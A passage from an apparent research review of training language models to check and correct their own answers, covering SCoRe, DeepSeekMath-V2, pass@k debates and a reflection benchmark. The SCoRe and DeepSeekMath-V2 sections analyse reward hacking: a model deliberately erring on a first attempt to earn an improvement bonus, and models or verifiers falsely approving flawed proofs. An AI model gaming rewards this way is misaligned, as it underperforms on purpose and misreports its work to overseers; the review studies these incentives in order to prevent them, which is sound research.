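J_gen is the reward for the responses, J_ver is the reward for correct verdicts on the labeled examples, and J_part measures the "yes" votes on failed responses. The two λ values weight the last two terms.

| Training, 100 steps | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9% |
| Labeled examples, three votes, λ_p = 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Same, with λ_p = 0.1 | 75.6% |
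| Same, plus the model's own recent responses | 76.3% |
| Same, with eight votes instead of three | 77.0% |

A stronger penalty did worse, possibly because it discourages every "yes" vote on a response that fails the checklist, including correct votes. For example, if a response has three bullet points about Paris but uses the forbidden word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct "yes" votes about the bullet points.

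The remedy turned a large loss into a gain of about three points, but these runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the model would stay stable for 400. A separate judge worked much better. When gpt-oss-20b answered the checklist questions, the same starting model reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. Self-grading avoids running another model, but here it missed most of the improvement that the separate judge achieved.

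### Rewarding improvement between attempts

A developer could reward a model for improving its answer, without using verdicts. Google DeepMind did this with SCoRe in September 2024, before DeepSeek-R1. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer a question, told it that its solution might contain an error, and asked it to answer again. They gave the same instruction whether the first answer was right or wrong.

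The researchers first tried fine-tuning, which failed in two opposite ways. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
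| Same, plus examples where a right answer stays right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Same, plus examples where a right answer stays right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged could make it stop changing any answers. A model trained on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own. RISE had a similar result with verdicts.

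Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer had a similar problem. A model can earn the full reward on the training questions by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to correct errors. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the difference in accuracy between them did not grow.

SCoRe addresses this in two stages. In the first, training rewards only the second answer, while a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the base model would have written. This gives the model mistakes to practice on. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement:

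b = α (r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and SCoRe set α to 10.

At first sight, this bonus rewards deliberate mistakes. Suppose a model can solve 80% of problems and training maximizes the total, r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁). If the model gives its best answer both times, it earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 on average, because the bonus averages zero. If it deliberately gets the first answer wrong and then gives its best answer, it earns 0.8 + 0.8α on average, which is more than 1.6 whenever α is above 1. With α at 10, the average is 8.8.

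SCoRe doesn't maximize that total, however. According to an appendix, training credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the words of the first answer earn r₁ and none of the later bonus. A deliberate error would lose 0.8 points on average and gain nothing in return. The second answer earns r₂ plus the bonus:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 |
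| Right | Wrong | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. The bonus therefore works mainly by giving the second attempt much more weight.

The protection depends on this rule for assigning credit. If the first answer also received a fraction γ of the later reward, its credit would be r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)], and getting it right would directly add 1 − γα. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which makes this amount +0.2. A right first answer was still rewarded, and the model went back to not changing its answers. With α = 10 and the same γ, the amount would be −7, and the model would be strongly rewarded for deliberately getting the first answer wrong.

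The results show no sign of deliberate errors. First-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. Penalties for moving away from the base model also limited how much first answers could change.

Before training, the model's second attempt at MATH problems was 11.2 points less accurate than its first. After SCoRe training, it was 4.4 points more accurate. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. The model mostly learned to leave right answers alone when told that there might be an error. It still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from just under 10%.

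On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model learned more about correction itself. The share of problems where it fixed a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether revising an answer was better than starting again, which many studies of reflection don't do. They had the model write 32 solutions to each MATH problem and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all 32 were fresh attempts, and by 10.5 points when half were first attempts and half were revisions of them.

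The bonus caused only part of this improvement. Without it, the gain between attempts was 2.6 points instead of 4.4. S²R later adopted SCoRe's conclusion that fine-tuning alone rarely teaches correction, but it has no improvement bonus. *SRPO* has one, but it is too small for a model to increase its reward by making a deliberate error.

### Rewarding an honest assessment of a proof

A proof has no final answer to compare, and its conclusion can be right even when its reasoning is faulty. In November 2025, DeepSeek introduced a model that writes a proof and then grades it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained only on final answers often declare faulty proofs valid. Their own proof generator also tended to call its proofs correct when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

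The verifier is another language model. It lists the problems in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The generator's reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 s + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

- R_format is 1 if the proof and the self-assessment follow the required format.
- s is the verifier's score for the proof.
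- s′ is the score the generator gives its own proof.
- R_meta is a rating of the self-assessment, based on whether the problems it lists are real and justify its score.

The table gives some possible rewards, assuming correct formatting and a self-assessment that gets the full rating.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
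| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns at most 0.24 for deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting that it is bad, so the reward doesn't encourage this. If the model finds a flaw before finishing, it can earn much more by repairing the proof than by reporting the flaw.

Honest grading increases a model's reward most on hard problems. If 80% of its proofs are perfect and the rest are worthless, the model averages a reward of 0.80 by claiming success every time and 0.848 by grading honestly. If only 20% are perfect, the averages are 0.20 and 0.392. A model trained mostly on easy problems would therefore have little incentive to stop approving every proof.

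All of this assumes that the verifier is right. A faulty proof that the verifier wrongly accepts earns the full reward, and a self-assessment that makes the same mistake counts as honest. DeepSeek therefore trained the verifier in several steps. Mathematicians first graded a sample of model-written proofs, and the verifier earned a reward for predicting their scores. But it could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons.

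To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's written analyses and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed just as accurate. Because the same ratings were used to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, some of that increase may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

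The meta-verifier only checks whether the problems the verifier reports are real, so it can't catch errors that the verifier missed. To catch those, DeepSeek had the system analyze each new proof many times. A reported problem counted only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof was labeled correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a flawed proof would still enter the training data labeled as correct if every analysis missed its errors.

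The finished model could use its own assessments to improve its proofs and to choose among them. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it wrote a proof, graded it, and revised it up to seven times. Average quality improved substantially with more rounds. The researchers also took the proof that the model had rated highest out of 32 for each problem, and the verifier scored these proofs well above the average.

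With far more computation, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. But they reflect better proof writing and an extensive search as well as the self-assessment reward. In the search, the system revised a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. Running the same search with a generator trained on the proof score alone would have shown how much the self-assessment reward added.

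### Training on recovery from errors

A model can also learn from examples of recovery without any reward for checking. In *Reflective Recovery* (September 2026), Chen, Pi and colleagues took this approach with two models distilled from R1. They collected failed attempts at about 3,000 mathematics problems, cut each attempt off halfway, and had the model continue from there five times. They then fine-tuned the model on the continuations that reached the right answer. Training ignored the first half of each attempt, so the model learned only the recovery.

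For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of ordinary correct solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 34.7% with ordinary solutions and to 37.5% with recoveries. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0% to 43.3% with ordinary solutions and to 45.3% with recoveries.

The advantage may not come from learning to recover. Nobody checked whether the first half of each failed attempt contained an error, so some "recoveries" may just be continuations of a good start. The recovery examples also come only from problems the model had failed at least once, while the ordinary solutions include problems it always gets right. Training on harder problems could explain a difference of two or three points.

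The researchers also counted phrases in the two models' responses to AIME 2024. Both models wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" about equally often, but the recovery model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the other model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. The researchers infer that the recovery model actively monitors its reasoning and recovers from errors.

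The raw counts don't support that inference because, like DeepSeek's word counts, they don't show whether the model had made a mistake or fixed it. Every training example continues from the middle of a failed attempt, where admissions of error are natural, so the model could have learned to write them more often without getting better at finding errors.

The researchers could have tested recovery directly with their own method, by cutting off failed attempts at new problems and comparing how often each model reached the right answer from there. Doing the same with successful attempts would have shown whether the recovery model had become more likely to abandon correct work, which is a risk because every recovery example follows a failed attempt.

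Increasing the training data from 8,000 to 10,000 ordinary correct solutions lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.3% to 30.0%, which the paper attributes to a lack of error recovery. But the decline isn't specific to training on correct solutions. In another of the paper's experiments, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% over the same range when the model was trained on a single round of recoveries. It reached 43.3% with 10,000 examples only when some came from a second round, in which the researchers repeated the procedure on recoveries that had failed.

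### Which studies counted corrections?

Final accuracy shows only the net effect of fixing some answers and spoiling others, and it also rises when first attempts get better. Only two of the six studies counted both the fixed answers and the spoiled ones.

| Method | What training favors | Counts wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled? |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | A correct verdict on a finished answer | No, only the accuracy of solutions and verdicts |
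| S²R | A right last answer, or correct solutions and verdicts at each step | Yes, both |
| Soft-SVeRL | A good score from the model's own checklist | No, only final accuracy |
| SCoRe | A second answer better than the first | Yes, both |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A good proof and an honest assessment of it | No, only the quality of proofs |
| Reflective Recovery | Reaching a right answer from a failed start | No, only final accuracy and phrase counts |

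Some tests give the model no chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. In *ReflectEvo* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reflects only after a program has told it that its answer is wrong. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BIG-bench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, rose from 38.2% on the first attempt to 71.2% on the second after training on its own reflections. But because only wrong answers are retried, a second attempt can't lower accuracy, and even a guess can raise it. Before that training, trying again without reflecting raised accuracy to 52.4%, and reflecting first raised it to 51.0%. The test also doesn't measure how well a model picks which answers to recheck, which it has to do when working on its own.

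The best evidence that rewards can improve checking comes from S²R and SCoRe. Both studies used models that write separate, complete attempts, so it is clear when to check each one. Neither tested the long traces of R1-style models, where a "wait" can come in the middle of a calculation and no program can check whether the work so far is right.

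## Is it right to call this emergent reasoning?

R1-Zero's reflection is emergent in the sense that DeepSeek neither asked for it nor rewarded it directly. The evidence is much weaker if "emergent" means that reinforcement learning created the behavior, or that the behavior made the model better at mathematics. The word can carry any of three claims:

- New: the base model could not already do it.
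- Untaught: nobody gave the model examples of it or rewarded it for its own sake.
- Effective: it is what made the model more accurate.

A model could learn "wait" from web forums, write it more often after training that did not target the word, and gain nothing from it. Reinforcement learning would not have taught the model this behavior, but the behavior would be neither new nor effective.

### DeepSeek's case

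DeepSeek makes all three claims for R1-Zero. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, its researchers argue that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, so training a model to imitate them can hold it back. R1-Zero skipped that training and explored ways of reasoning "independent of human priors". That independence applies only to the reinforcement learning, since people wrote much of the text the base model was trained on.

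The base model may have learned to reflect from the output of earlier reasoning models. To rule this out, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies on its own.

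The release date means the model could not have copied its reflection from o1-style traces, but the model could still have copied it from human discussions of mathematics. The comparison also measures only accuracy and does not count reflection before and after training. It therefore shows that the model improved without being taught, but does not show that its reflection was new.

Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek comes close to its critics' view. Its early attempts to train models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models became repetitive as their responses grew longer. Training worked once the researchers used models with 32 billion parameters or more. They also write that V3-Base had seen enough reasoning in pretraining to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good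 ones.

DeepSeek supports its claim that reflection is effective by comparing R1 with majority voting. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. DeepSeek attributes the difference to R1's ability to backtrack and correct itself, whereas separate attempts can't build on one another. But GPT-4o is a different model with different pretraining, and R1's long traces also contain a lot of planning and calculation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from self-correction.

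The supplement also warns that the "vivid reasoning patterns" users see mainly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", don't indicate human-like intelligence, and may lead users to trust the model too much. This disclaimer is about R1's edited cold-start data, which R1-Zero never trained on. So DeepSeek concedes that it taught R1 its style, but it doesn't withdraw its claim about R1-Zero.

### Amplified behavior, or a symptom?

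The researchers who found reflection in base models dispute that it is new in reasoning models. They think reinforcement learning amplifies behavior learned in pretraining. Most of them accept that this happens without anyone teaching the model to reflect, and some, including the Sea AI Lab team, think reinforcement learning also makes reflection more useful. Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest case for their view, because it hardly ever checked its work before reinforcement learning and often did afterwards. Whether that counts as new behavior depends on how rare a behavior must be before we say a model lacks it.

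d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead attack the claim that the behavior is effective. They interpret reasoning shifts as symptoms of unstable inference, because shifts on mathematics problems went with wrong answers and did not become more helpful as training continued. This interpretation fits their data, but so does the less damning one that models change course because an attempt is already failing.

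### Should anyone read the traces as thought?

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's intermediate text reasoning or thinking. They accept that writing out this text makes models more accurate, but deny that a reader can treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

When a person says "aha", the word signals a sudden change in what they think. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no such internal state, since its next step differs from the last only by one extra token in the text. They are right about the mechanics, but a model computes each token from everything before it. If the text contains a contradiction, the model's activations can change in response before it writes "aha", and the word could be a sign of that change. Only measurement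 can show whether it usually is, and the results in *Reasoning Theater* were mixed.

Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained small models to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm whose steps a program can check. The models often found a correct path even after writing an invalid trace. The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the search steps for a different maze. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, and dipped only when the two kinds were mixed.

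They suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more to a model's performance than whether the text makes sense. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. *Beyond Semantics*, from the same line of work, also reports that models trained on corrupted traces did better on unfamiliar tasks.

The maze results show that a trace can help a model without being meaningful to a reader, but not that the content of R1's traces is irrelevant to R1. R1 became more accurate when Feng and colleagues deleted a failed branch from its reasoning, so the text had been affecting the result. This is compatible with Kambhampati and colleagues' proposal that the text works as an addition to the prompt, which the model has learned to write for itself. Such an addition only has to make the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can follow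 it.

They also give a practical reason to avoid words like "thinking". In a study by members of the group, people who saw a reasoning trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, agree that traces are not faithful explanations, but offer a more positive account of what they do. They ask the reader to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing all memory every ten seconds. Each time, you can read the board and add one word. The words on the board are essential, because nothing else survives, but an observer might misunderstand them. In symbols, a model's text grows as

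S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ adds the new token to the end.

Levy and colleagues use the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones. A program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but those numbers don't show the rule it used. It could even add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again later, which would mislead anyone reading them. They suggest that "I need to reconsider this approach" might also stand for something other than reconsideration. They haven't shown that it does, but the idea explains how a phrase could affect the model's answer without meaning what it appears to mean.

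Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that a model which imitates thinking out loud, tests the steps it produces and builds on them is reasoning, even if it lacks common sense and fails in ways people wouldn't. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that standard definitions of reasoning don't fit what language models compute.

This dispute is partly about vocabulary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) remarks that the word "reasoning" is badly stretched if the traces are not necessarily meaningful or causal. But Kempt and Lavie also rely on the factual premise that models identify and correct their own errors. Models can do this, though the measurements suggest that they seldom do so once they have written down an answer. A model can therefore reason in Kempt and Lavie's sense and still often write "wait"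 where the word plays no part in the reasoning.

### Pass@k and the capacity dispute

Researchers have also asked whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

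Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% but lowers it on B to zero.

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model can solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

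Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

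A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems that it had solved at least once. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one response contained a valid solution. They also selected correct base-model responses to the hardest AIME 2024 questions from 2,048 samples. These responses tended to be long and reflective, which is further evidence that successful reflection can occur before reinforcement learning, at least rarely.

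Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base model's reach. To support this, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) )

Here x is the problem, y_t is the token at position t, and T is the length of the response. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical responses.

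This part of the evidence is thin because it covers only two AIME problems, and an average over a whole response can hide a few unlikely tokens that decide the outcome. Ten tokens that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token response by only about 7% compared with ten that were certain. The Qwen Pilot team's experiments suggest that a few dozen tokens can account for most of the benefit of training, although the base model usually ranked those tokens highly too.

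In these experiments, distillation, by contrast, let a model solve more problems by learning from a teacher. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's traces beat its base model at every number of attempts.

Pass@256 is also an imperfect test of what a model can't do. If the trained model in the example still solved problem B once in 1,000 attempts, it would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves "capability expansion" for problems that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Hardly any problem would meet this stricter definition, because a model that samples from its full range of possible tokens gives every text some tiny probability. In practice, whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the researcher allows.

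### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, is the usual counterexample to Yue and colleagues. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that *ProRL* found sustained expansion on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of problem, but a plateau on others.

Later work suggests that both sides measured something real. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as outcome rewards that a program can check. The model learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it increasingly lost the ability to solve others, so a flat or falling average can hide real gains. When the researchers restricted updates to the group with the lowest success rate, pass@256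 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained a small network to classify images, with some classes much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. Training on the rare classes at first increased the share of images the network could classify correctly within k attempts, but this share later fell as the network forgot the common classes. The share did not fall this way in a network that started from random values and so had nothing to forget.

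They argue that language models behave similarly. On unfamiliar tasks, models have little existing performance to lose, so the gains show up in pass@k. On mathematics, losses on easier problems can cancel out the gains. An image classifier is very different from a reasoning model, but the explanation fits both the successes in *ProRL* and the declines that Yue and colleagues found.

Developers can also train models on problems just beyond their current ability. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a curriculum on five models. Ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8.

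In each of three rounds, researchers gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems. The model had needed more than 32 attempts to solve half of these and had failed to solve the other half in 256 attempts. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They had told the teacher to include explicit self-reflection, so this is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves, but not that a model learns to reflect without being taught.

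Reinforcement learning now seems able to add abilities in some cases, but ordinary training on familiar mathematics still seems mostly to make models more reliable at producing solutions they could already find. This is useful to anyone who can't check 256 answers to find a correct one.

But these studies count problems solved, so a higher pass@256 doesn't show that the model got better at noticing its mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) addresses that question more directly and finds that training improved behavior by changing the final output probabilities, without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

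### What new proofs can show

In 2026, language models proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Kambhampati told Science News that it is generally impossible to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory, but a model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written. These results therefore show that models can reason to new conclusions, at least if reasoning means working out something that wasn't already known.

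Verified proofs don't show that phrases like "wait" helped the model reach them. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what the model wrote along the way, and a finished proof doesn't reveal which parts of the trace mattered. Verified proofs also don't settle the pass@k dispute. When a program can check proofs, one success in thousands of attempts is enough, so a search can exploit solutions that a model would only rarely find. Kambhampati and colleagues still recommend this kind of checking, since they want trust to be based on verifying the solution rather than on how the trace reads.

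### Scoring changes of hypothesis

AhaPro, the rebus benchmark by Guo and colleagues, tests whether reflection is effective, and its test doesn't rely on phrases. It describes each point in a trace by the model's candidate answers, the clues the model is using, and whether those clues support or contradict the candidates. "Wait" or a failed check marks only a possible aha moment. The moment counts as real only if it revises an earlier interpretation, has an identifiable trigger, and rests on evidence from the puzzle.

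The researchers then check whether the model found a better interpretation and kept it. They score an interpretation on whether the answer is right, how many of the necessary clues it uses, and whether the clues fit the answer. Multiplying the first three columns below gives the share of possible aha moments that led to a lasting improvement.

| Model | Real change of interpretation | Of those, found a better one | Of those, kept it | Lasting improvement |
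|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.2% | 47.4% | 89.2% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.0% | 53.2% | 82.8% | 23% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 44.3% | 59.8% | 75.5% | 20% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 43.6% | 69.0% | 39.8% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 6% |

The other six models fall within the same range. A substantial minority of apparent aha moments therefore led to lasting improvement, but most did not. Those failed at different stages in different models. Kimi K2.6, for example, seldom really changed its interpretation.

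The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. Guo and colleagues had two language models label 50 traces, and the models' labels for individual events matched with an F1 score of 76.7% (100% would be perfect agreement). Both labelers were also among the eleven models tested. Because a right answer is part of the score, it is unsurprising that many corrections coincided with a successful aha moment. The benchmark covers only finished models, so it can't show whether training created the ability.

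Guo and colleagues also counted aha moments on other tasks and found an average of 0.53 per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per AIME 2024 problem and 0.03 per MATH500 problem. The MATH500 average is about one aha moment for every 33 problems, although reasoning models often re-check their answers several times per problem.
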